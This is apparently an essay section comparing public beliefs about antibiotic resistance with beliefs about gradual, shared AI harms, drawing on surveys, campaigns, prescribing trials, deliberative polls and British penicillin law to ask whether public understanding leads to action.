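Many Americans worry about what other people will do with AI. Announcing a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so worry about misuse must be very widespread. People who worry about misuse at least know that they can't protect themselves by being careful. But much of diffuse AI risk has no culprit, because it comes from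 ordinary use by people who mean no harm. The French participants who blamed farmers and careless patients similarly overlooked how correct use of antibiotics contributes to resistance.

Other evidence comes from what people mention without prompting. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot in August 2025. Some participants read only what the user was trying to do, such as find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. They mostly mentioned problems a user could see in the output, with 27.8% of responses describing poor answers and 26.7% describing invented ones. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data.

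The design partly explains this. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine being the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged them from seeing users as a source of harm. When asked more generally about AI's impact before they read a scenario, some participants mentioned gradual and shared harms. Job losses appeared in 12.8% of the answers, environmental damage in 11.6% and a loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%. So people think of bad answers when asked about using a chatbot and of society when asked about AI's impact, but their responses don't show that they connect the two.

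When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the possible harms, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. Only 11.6% named the people who use AI. One of those who did wrote that it was "really the user's responsibility" to understand AI's limitations, which is close to the idea that careful use is enough. The participants were mostly keen users from an online panel, and 85% had used ChatGPT, so the shares don't represent the whole country.

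### "I use AI carefully, so its risks do not concern me"

Respondents to these surveys were not asked whether they agree with this statement, so we don't know how many would. It is the closest AI equivalent of the belief that using antibiotics correctly keeps a person safe. People who accept it assume that AI's risks reach them through their own use and that careful use removes those risks. Both assumptions are true for some harms.

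Advice about using AI carefully is worth following. A lawyer who checks every case a chatbot cites won't submit an invented one to a court, and a cook who reads the ingredients won't serve nuts to an allergic friend. People who keep medical details out of a chatbot reduce the chance that those details will leak, and people who still write their own first drafts probably keep the skill. Careful use can also protect others, for instance when someone checks a claim before passing it on.

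| Harm | Does the user's own care prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false answer | Largely | The user can check the answer against an independent source. |
| Losing one's own skills | Largely | The user can keep practising. |
| Exposure of personal information | Partly | Employers, doctors and friends can also enter information about a person. |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Hardly | The criminal chooses the tool. The victim can only be suspicious of calls. |
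| Fewer jobs for beginners | No | Employers decide whom to hire. |
| A shortage of experienced professionals | No | Other people's training determines whether a good surgeon or engineer is available. |
| Loss of trust in news and documents | No | Doubt about fakes also falls on genuine material. |
| Loss of political influence | No | A government that no longer depends on people's work and taxes has less reason to listen to any of them. |

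The lower half of the table includes most of the harms that writers on diffuse AI risk worry about. Some may never become serious, but any that do will affect careful users too.

People who try to avoid AI can still be affected by it. In one scenario that Li and colleagues adapted from reported incidents, a bored user asks for fun places to visit nearby and receives a real person's name, email address and phone number. The person whose details are disclosed may never have used a chatbot. About half of American adults say they don't use one, and 54% of these non-users told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason. But 60% of all adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so at least 11% read AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

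People may also underestimate how often AI reaches them through others. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that Americans underestimated how many people use chatbots to write messages, putting the share at 42.4% on average. They also thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were substantially less likely to do so than the general population. The Reuters Institute concluded instead that people judge others' use of AI quite well, because 36% of respondents thought ordinary people used it "always" or "often" and 34% used it weekly themselves. But the 36% is the share of respondents who thought others used AI that often, not an estimate of how many people do, so its closeness to 34% doesn't show that their opinion is accurate.

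People can accept a general danger and still exempt themselves. In WHO's survey, at least 27% of respondents must have said both that resistance could affect them or their family and that they were not at risk if they took their antibiotics correctly. Similarly, the 71% of Americans who expect their information to become less secure could still believe that using AI carefully would protect them. Asking whether AI will harm "you" can't show whether people hold this belief, so the question has to mention care.

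Someone who says they use AI carefully can also mean that their use doesn't harm others. But whether it adds to a shortage of skilled people depends on whether it replaces the practice beginners would get, and a firm that uses AI very carefully can still stop hiring beginners.

### Which answers can be marked wrong

Researchers can say that people are wrong to believe the body becomes resistant to antibiotics, because scientists have known for more than 80 years that bacteria become resistant. Only some questions about AI have answers settled enough for researchers to judge the public's beliefs this way.

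| Question | Can a survey mark answers wrong? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does a language model produce text? | Yes, if the wording is exact | The process is known, but products add search and other tools. |
| Can AI harm someone who doesn't use it? | Yes, for particular harms | Fraud with cloned voices is one example. |
| How much has AI reduced the hiring of beginners? | Not yet | Economists disagree about the evidence. |
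| How serious are AI's risks to society? | No | The answer depends on forecasts and on what people value. |

Even questions about the mechanism need careful wording. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used a test question that asks whether language models "generate text" by predicting the next most likely word, copying text, using search engines, or following strict rules. "Using search engines" is easier to mark wrong because the question asks how the model generates text, rather than what "AI" does when it responds. But "the next most likely word" is imprecise, since models often pick one of several likely words, a point reflected in another question in the same test.

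The problem is much worse for questions about worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks "very serious". Whether a survey found Democrats better or worse informed about AI would depend on whether it scored that answer as correct or as alarmist, so the result would not measure knowledge. Even with antibiotic resistance, where the mechanism is settled, researchers had trouble judging people's concern against the death toll.

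People can also have the same level of concern for very different reasons. Someone who isn't worried may never have thought about AI, or may have read Narayanan and Kapoor and agree that it will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Someone who is very worried may be thinking of *The Terminator* or of Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. AI researchers disagree about how important alignment is, so there are informed people on both sides.

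Wording also changes how concerned the public appears. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys. In one of them, a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes an October poll in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, leaving almost nobody in between. The positive share is more than four times as high in the second poll, although the questions differ in other ways. Roser's main finding is that negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. The American public is therefore not complacent about AI in general, but this doesn't show whether people have noticed the gradual harms.

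Enock and Margetts asked people in Britain about the benefits and risks of chatbots separately. 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have been both. A question that makes people choose between the two would not show this overlap.

### Two draft survey questions

A fair question about diffuse AI risk would ask who can be affected and how, and leave the level of worry to a separate question. It would describe a concrete situation, because participants in Li's study thought of a wider range of harms when they were given one. It would not assume that the respondent is the user, and it would offer "don't know" as an answer. The survey should also identify people who agree with everything, because someone who accepts two opposing statements isn't expressing a view. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026)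 includes such a pair, that human doctors will still be better than AI at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years and that AI will be as good or better.

The first draft tests whether people see that AI can affect someone who doesn't use it, and its answers can be marked:

*Imagine someone who never uses AI. Could each of these things happen to that person? Answer yes, no or don't know.*

| Statement | Correct answer |
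|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and asks them for money. | Yes |
| A company that would have hired them has AI do the work instead. | Yes |
| A chatbot gives them a wrong answer to a question they typed in. | No |
| They get worse at writing because they let AI write for them. | No |

Someone who says "yes" to everything gets only half the answers right. Someone who thinks AI puts people at risk only through their own use of it would say "no" to the first two statements. Both are only about what could happen, so economists' disagreement about how many jobs AI has removed doesn't affect the marking.

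The second draft has no correct answer. It tests whether people think that care prevents a gradual harm, by showing an extra sentence, here in brackets, to a random half of the respondents:

*Suppose that most companies give AI the simple tasks on which new employees used to learn. [Each company checks the AI's work carefully, and there are few mistakes.] After 15 years, would there be more experienced workers in these jobs than today, fewer, about the same number, or don't you know?*

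If the extra sentence makes people much less likely to answer "fewer," they probably find careful use reassuring even about a harm that doesn't come from mistakes. The researchers wouldn't have to decide whether a shortage will really occur. With 2,000 respondents, a difference of up to about four percentage points could be due to chance. Even if the difference were larger, the researchers would need to ask people to explain their answers, because some might reason that companies would have to keep training people since careful checking requires experienced staff.

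## Does better public understanding lead to action?

Researchers can partly test whether better understanding changes how people use antibiotics, because pharmacies and insurers keep prescription records. People who understand resistance might take fewer antibiotics or press their governments for stricter rules. There is much more evidence about antibiotic use than about political pressure.

### Knowing about resistance and still expecting antibiotics

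CIDRAP's *Despite awareness of drug resistance, misconceptions about antibiotic use remain* describes a survey of 2,101 adults in southwest Virginia, published in 2026. In the survey, 89.4% said that unnecessary antibiotic use can produce resistant bacteria, but 80.7% expected an antibiotic at least some of the time for a sore throat or bronchitis, which viruses usually cause. These percentages imply that at least 70% of respondents gave both answers.

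Some of these people weren't mistaken. Bacteria cause a minority of sore throats, and penicillin is a standard treatment for strep throat, so expecting an antibiotic "some of the time" is defensible. Patients may also have meant only that they thought their doctor would prescribe antibiotics, because that happened last time. The survey also measured expectations rather than antibiotic use.

The survey does suggest that people find general knowledge hard to apply. Only 15.9% agreed that antibiotics can kill viruses and 11.9% were unsure, so about 72% must have known that they can't. At least 53% therefore knew this and still expected an antibiotic at times. Many may not have realised that bronchitis is usually viral. The researchers recommend simpler messages, for example that antibiotics don't help viral colds, but about 70% of respondents already knew that antibiotics don't work for coughs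 and colds. A message that named bronchitis would probably teach more people something new.

The respondents may also have known more than their neighbours. *Patient and Community Perspectives on Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance* (Baffoe-Bonnie, Swann and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same survey, run from July to September 2023. The researchers emailed a random selection of patients but also recruited through social media and posters, which tend to attract people already interested in the subject.

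Patients' knowledge may matter less than what their doctors do. In Virginia, 82.8% of survey respondents trusted their doctor or nurse to advise them on whether they needed antibiotics. *Interacting factors associated with Low antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections*, a Swedish study, examined why some clinics prescribe little. Almost half of the patients surveyed thought that antibiotics work against viruses, and 24% expected a prescription. Patients who expected one were significantly more common at the clinics that prescribed little, which is the opposite of what we would see if patients' expectations determined prescribing. Doctors at those clinics began with open questions about what the patient wanted, and mentioned antibiotics only once they had decided that the patient needed them. A comparison of clinics can't prove that this approach caused the low prescribing, but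 it shows that doctors can prescribe little to patients who misunderstand the drugs.

AI users could have the same difficulty applying what they know. A manager may agree that a profession needs to train beginners and still not notice that a trainee would have learned from working on the report she assigns to a chatbot. Telling her that AI can erode skills would add little, because she would need to know which tasks in her own office matter for training. Most AI users have no equivalent of a doctor to tell them this.

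### What public campaigns have achieved

The best-known success is France's "antibiotics are not automatic" campaign, which began in 2002. *Significant Reduction of Antibiotic Use in the Community after a Nationwide Campaign* (Sabuncu, David and colleagues, 2009) evaluated its results up to 2007. Total antibiotic use fell by 26.5%, according to a later French study, *Perceptions and attitudes about antibiotic resistance in the general public*. Prescriptions for children fell most (Huttner and Harbarth, 2009, *Antibiotics Are Not Automatic Anymore*).

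A fall of a quarter is large, but the campaign covered the whole country, so there is no comparison group that went without it. The campaign also targeted doctors as well as the public. Over the years, French health authorities have sent representatives to visit doctors, shown them how their prescribing compares with that of colleagues, supported the use of rapid tests, and paid them an annual allowance that depends partly on their antibiotic prescribing. Patients' attitudes may have had little to do with the fall.

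Two studies of French children show how hard it is to separate the possible causes of a change in antibiotic use. *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness*, a rapid systematic review, summarises both and lists no comparison group for either. In one, researchers gave guidelines to more than 90% of the targeted family doctors in one area during the national campaign. The number of children treated with an antibiotic halved between 1999 and 2008, although doctors saw about as many respiratory infections as before. This suggests that doctors were treating the same illnesses differently, but the reason could have been the guidelines, the national campaign or parents asking for antibiotics less often.

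The other study found that the share of consultations leading to an antibiotic fell from 20–26% in 2000–2004 to about 14% in the following years. The number of consultations also fell, from 14.1 million in 2001 to 10.4 million in 2010. A change in doctors' habits would not directly explain why fewer families came, so parents may have learned that a cold doesn't need a doctor. But families could also have stopped coming because they no longer expected a prescription. France was also introducing a vaccine against pneumococcus, a common cause of ear infections and pneumonia, during the same decade, which could have reduced the need for consultations.

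Most campaigns, like France's, address doctors and the public together. *How to improve antibiotic awareness campaigns*, a WHO survey of 60 campaigns, found that 48 targeted both groups. The most common message, which 78% of the campaigns used, was that misuse and overuse cause resistance. Nearly nine in ten of the Virginia respondents already knew this.

Systematic reviews have had few studies to work with. *Public target interventions to reduce the inappropriate use of medicines* found 25 attempts to influence the public on antibiotics, from a period of about 25 years. Burstein, Trajano and colleagues (2019), in *Communication interventions to promote the public's awareness of antibiotics*, reviewed American programmes and explained the reasoning behind them. Doctors prescribe antibiotics partly because they think patients expect them, so educating patients should reduce prescribing. This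 works only if patients notice the message, apply it to their own illness and change what they expect, and doctors realise that patients' expectations have changed. A campaign can therefore improve people's knowledge without affecting prescriptions.

Two further French campaigns, which continued until 2012, were less successful than the first. The first campaign may have already removed the prescriptions that doctors and patients found easiest to give up. Antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals still fell by 18% between 2009 and 2019, but France remained one of Europe's heaviest users.

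Many people seem to have changed their behaviour without understanding resistance. Participants in Essilini and colleagues' discussions still remembered the slogan more than 15 years later, although many of them thought that the body becomes resistant, rather than the bacteria. The slogan told people what to expect from a doctor and didn't mention bacteria. A similar slogan for AI might tell firms to let trainees write the first draft, without explaining how a language model works or why a profession could run short of experts.

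Such a slogan would have to work without the help that French doctors provided. Patients who forgot the campaign still needed a prescription, but people who forget the advice about first drafts can open a chatbot at once. The slogan's effect would be at least as hard to measure as the French campaign's, because AI products change every few months and a new model could also change how people use them.

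### Letters to doctors who prescribe a lot

Michael Hallsworth and colleagues published an English trial in 2016 that tested measures for doctors and patients separately. They identified 1,581 general practices whose prescribing rates were in the top fifth for their area, and randomly chose half to receive a letter from England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies. The letter told each practice that it was prescribing more antibiotics than 80% of practices in its area, and suggested a few simple ways to prescribe less.

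Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter prescribed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, compared with 131.3 in the others. That is a reduction of 3.3%, or about 73,000 prescriptions. Partway through the trial, the researchers randomly divided the practices again and sent half of them posters and leaflets encouraging patients to use fewer antibiotics. These had no significant effect on prescribing.

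Waiting-room posters are a weak form of public education, and the researchers followed their effect for only about four months. A long television campaign might do more. The letter's effect, a 3.3% fall, was much smaller than the 26.5% fall in France, but a letter is very cheap. Because the letter was randomly assigned, it almost certainly caused the 3.3% fall, whereas nobody knows how much of the French fall would have happened anyway.

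An American trial gives a better idea of how long such effects last. Every month for 18 months, researchers emailed doctors to tell them whether they were among the "top performers", who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics for respiratory infections. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported in 2017 that in the year after the emails stopped, these doctors' rate of unnecessary prescribing rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, while the control group's fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The effect had weakened after a year but was still substantial.

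These doctors learned that they were prescribing more than their colleagues and that someone was tracking their prescriptions. None of them needed to learn that overuse causes resistance. Similar comparisons might also influence firms that use AI. For example, a professional body could write to the law firms that train the fewest beginners for their size and tell them how they compare with other firms.

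The method would be harder to apply to AI developers. Developers usually profit from heavier use, while English family doctors do not earn more by prescribing more antibiotics. Regulators can also count prescriptions more easily than they can measure lost skills or trust. A comparison could even make matters worse, because a company that learned it was testing its models longer than its rivals might test less. The English letters avoided this problem because they went only to the heaviest prescribers. Liability for harm or payments for good conduct, like the allowance for French doctors, would give developers a stronger reason to change than a letter comparing them with their rivals.

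### Advice at the moment of decision

A doctor who isn't sure whether an infection is bacterial can write a delayed prescription, which the patient should use only if the illness doesn't improve. Delayed prescriptions reduce antibiotic use, but *Using a decision support tool to reduce inappropriate antibiotic use* (Sievert, Gross and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nearly two-thirds of patients started the antibiotics on the day they received the prescription. Only 23.8% of the Virginia respondents said anyone had told them about delayed prescriptions.

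Sievert and colleagues tested whether a WHO leaflet would help people wait before taking antibiotics. In an online game, 663 British adults imagined they had an ear infection and a delayed prescription. The game's ten rounds stood for the mornings and evenings of five days. In each round, players saw a symptom and decided whether to start antibiotics. The imagined infection was always viral, but players didn't know this, and three of the ten symptoms pointed to bacteria. Once players started the drugs, they had to continue until the end of the game.

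One group played without the leaflet. Four other groups saw it in every round, and three of these also had a symptom diary, questions about the player's values, or both. The groups with the leaflet took antibiotics in fewer rounds. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and explained only 1.6% of the variation between players. The diary and the questions didn't significantly improve on the leaflet alone.

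The rules of the game make this small effect more impressive. Players began with 100 points and lost four in every round with an untreated infection. Antibiotics stopped the loss if the infection was bacterial and did nothing if it was viral. Players who took them lost 0.2 points a round to side effects and added slightly to a shared penalty that represented resistance. A selfish player who thought a bacterial infection was as likely as a viral one should therefore have started treatment immediately. Waiting risked four points a round to save 0.2, which makes sense only if the chance of a bacterial infection is below about 5%. Sievert and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it suggests that the leaflet either persuaded players that their infection was viral or made them more willing to take a risk for others.

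The leaflet combined facts about resistance with the diagnosis, the doctor's recommendation and a list of warning signs, so nobody can tell which part worked. Players who saw it felt more supported and clearer about what mattered to them, but not significantly better informed, so reassurance may have contributed as much to the effect as knowledge. Players also stood to gain a bonus of less than £2, so the effect on someone with a painful ear could be larger or smaller. The experiment took place in one sitting, and nobody knows how long the effect would last.

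AI developers could give advice in this way more easily than doctors can, because they can display it every time someone uses the product. A chatbot for students could offer a hint first and the full answer only after the student tries the problem, as a delayed prescription offers a drug only after a wait. Many users would probably skip the attempt, as most patients skipped the wait. Developers could make skipping harder, but they might lose users. The leaflet also reinforced advice to wait that every player had received from a doctor, whereas a chatbot's users often have nobody giving them similar advice.

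### What people support after discussing resistance

Citizens might also influence what governments do. Polls give a poor picture of what rules people would support, because many respondents haven't thought about the subject. In a classic American experiment, between 20% and 40% of people gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. Mendelson, Siu and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*. They tried to find out what people would think after learning about resistance and discussing it.

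Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran deliberative polls with the Trinity Challenge, a health charity that Sally Davies now chairs, online between June and August 2024 in Brazil, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Tanzania. In a deliberative poll, people answer a questionnaire, study arguments for and against a set of proposals, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. Of the 2,419 participants, 1,280 spent about ten hours on the process over two days, and the other 1,139 only answered the questionnaires. The 45 proposals seemed likely to appear in, or fit with, a United Nations declaration that September.

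Overall support rose for 43 of the 45 proposals, as the organisers emphasised when they announced the results in July 2026, but many of the proposals already had high support. The table shows some of the proposals on which opinion moved least and most.

| Proposal, shortened | Participants | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to clean water, sanitation and vaccination | All six countries | 92.2% | 96.4% |
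| Record antibiotic resistance as a cause on death certificates | All six countries | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Let pharmacists supply basic antibiotics without a prescription | Tanzania | 41.3% | 72.5% |
| | Colombia | 67.9% | 54.6% |
| | Brazil | 57.1% | 47.3% |
| Ban antibiotics that are critical for humans from food production | Tanzania | 67.1% | 91.3% |
| | Brazil | 48.6% | 46.8% |

Across all six countries, support for letting pharmacists supply antibiotics without a prescription hardly changed, from 67.0% to 67.9%, because a sharp rise in Tanzania offset falls in Colombia and Brazil. Mendelson and colleagues suggest that people in countries with few doctors depend more on informal sellers, and that the importance of the meat industry may explain Brazilian doubts about farm bans. People who learn about the same problem can therefore reach opposite conclusions about what to do, depending on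 their needs. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling on Antimicrobial Resistance with the Trinity Challenge* describes opinion in all six countries as moving towards more ambitious action, which doesn't fit the Brazilian results on farming and access.

It is also unclear how much the discussions changed people's minds. People who only answered questionnaires were meant to serve as a comparison group, but the published comparison seems to use the participants' scores from before the discussion, so it can't show what the discussion added. The two groups also differed. In Nigeria, 74.2% of discussion participants had a university degree or similar qualification, compared with 47.8% of the comparison group. In Tanzania, more than a quarter of the comparison group were 55 or older, while no discussion participants were. Only 23% of the people invited in Brazil attended,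 and people willing to spend two days discussing antibiotics may be unusually open to persuasion.

After ten hours of learning and discussion, participants did better on most of the knowledge questions. One question asked what antibiotic resistance means, but its wrong answers were about viruses, drug manufacturers and medicine that makes people sicker. None of them was the most common misconception, that the body becomes resistant, so the polls can't show whether learning and discussion correct it.

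Participants also gave up nothing by supporting a proposal in a poll. They rated each one separately and could support all 45, whereas a government has to choose which to pay for. Most people want clean water whether or not they have heard of resistance. Nobody measured whether participants later took fewer antibiotics, accepted higher meat prices or voted differently. Many of the proposals appeared in the United Nations declaration, but this isn't evidence that the polls influenced it, because the organisers had chosen proposals that negotiators were already considering.

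Similar polls on AI could still be useful if they stated what people would have to give up for each proposal. A proposal that companies train more beginners would probably get overwhelming support. Researchers would learn more by asking whether people would accept higher legal fees, or a less helpful chatbot at work, to make that happen. They should also expect groups to disagree. After a discussion, people who can't afford a lawyer may want easier access to AI legal advice, even if they understand how it could affect the training of lawyers. Tanzanians who had learned about resistance likewise wanted easier access to antibiotics.

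### Rules made on expert advice

Britain restricted penicillin long before anyone surveyed the public about resistance. During the Second World War, the government controlled sales because soldiers needed the limited supply. By 1947 there was enough for everyone, but the Penicillin Act kept the drug off open sale, this time because of the danger of resistance. Stewart quotes a member of Parliament who called the bill "a pretty tall order" because penicillin was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug.

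In the debates, members of both houses spoke admiringly of Fleming, one of the four experts behind the bill, and one lord mentioned being his friend while pointing out a loophole. There is little sign that the public demanded the law. Companies even put penicillin in toothpaste and lipstick in the 1940s, so many customers evidently saw it as a harmless novelty. But public opinion may have helped indirectly, because Fleming's fame made the experts' advice hard for politicians to dismiss.

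The law also required little change from most people. Because of wartime controls, few were used to buying penicillin freely, and doctors kept control of the drug. AI regulators face a harder task because many people and firms already rely on AI. AI has famous scientists too, but they disagree publicly about how serious the risks are, so politicians can choose the expert they prefer.

In 1953 Parliament reversed part of its policy and allowed antibiotics in animal feed. The United States had licensed them for this use in 1951, and British farmers also wanted to fatten their livestock faster. Members of Parliament seem to have known about the risk of resistance at the time. One asked whether they had all "gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs to fatten them". Meat was still rationed in Britain, so any public pressure probably favoured cheaper pork over caution.

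Stewart leaves open whether Parliament misjudged the danger, weighed it reasonably against the need for food, or gave in to short-term financial interests. In any case, ignorance wasn't the main problem. Parliament had accepted the experts' warning six years earlier, but now it had a reason to accept more risk. A government that understands gradual AI harms could make the same choice if it expected AI to bring faster growth or cheaper public services.

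In 1969 a committee led by the zoologist Michael Swann concluded that antibiotics in feed were contributing to resistance. It recommended that farmers no longer be allowed to use medically important antibiotics freely to fatten animals, though they could still get them on a vet's prescription. Public concern probably played a larger part this time. Drug-resistant gut infections had killed babies in hospitals in north-east England in the winter of 1967–68, and journalists and politicians were asking about antibiotics on farms before the government set up the committee. Scientific evidence had also grown since 1953, so it isn't possible to say how much public concern added.

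The European Union didn't end the use of antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster until 2006, more than half a century after Britain allowed it. By then, farmers in many countries had built their businesses around the practice. Ending a profitable use of AI could take as long once industries depend on it. That is a reason to set rules early, even though the evidence of harm will be weaker at that stage.

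### Do rules need public support to last?

Even if experts and officials made most of these rules, people who want to inform the public can still argue that rules need public support to survive. *What and how can we learn from complex global problems* (Pitchforth, Gemma-Clare and colleagues, 2023) compares policy on antimicrobial resistance with policy on tobacco and climate change. One of its lessons is that social change and policy influence each other. The international treaty on tobacco control, adopted in 2003, took decades of effort. As fewer people smoked, governments could pass stricter laws, and those laws made smoking less normal. A ban on smoking in pubs would have been very hard to enforce in the 1950s, when most British men smoked.

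The history of penicillin only partly supports this argument. The ban on antibiotics in feed lasted just six years. Farmers had a clear reason to oppose it, while the people it protected couldn't know they were the ones it protected. But Britain has required prescriptions for penicillin for nearly 80 years, even though surveys in many countries have found that most people misunderstand resistance. Doctors and pharmacists have reasons to defend the requirement, and patients mostly trust them. A rule can therefore last without the public understanding its purpose, as long as an organised group wants to keep it and the people it restricts tolerate it.

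People may ignore a rule they can't practically follow. Pharmacies that ignore prescription laws often serve people who have no doctor nearby, and better understanding of resistance wouldn't give them one. The Nigerian participants in the deliberative polls preferred regulating informal sellers to restricting them. Regulation might do more to keep the drugs effective than a strict law that nobody follows.

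Some AI rules would have natural defenders. Medical and legal associations would probably support requiring trainees to do a certain amount of work without AI, partly because it would protect their members' jobs. Their support could keep the rule in place even after AI had become so reliable that the training no longer mattered. A rule requiring developers to test their models for longer has fewer organised defenders, because the companies would bear the cost and the benefit would be spread across everyone. Public support therefore matters more for such a rule.

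To provide that support, people would need to remember what the rule was for after several years without a disaster, when it would look like a pointless delay. They wouldn't need to know how a language model works. A poll taken before the rule came into force couldn't show whether they would remember, so researchers would have to ask again once people had waited for a product already on sale in another country.
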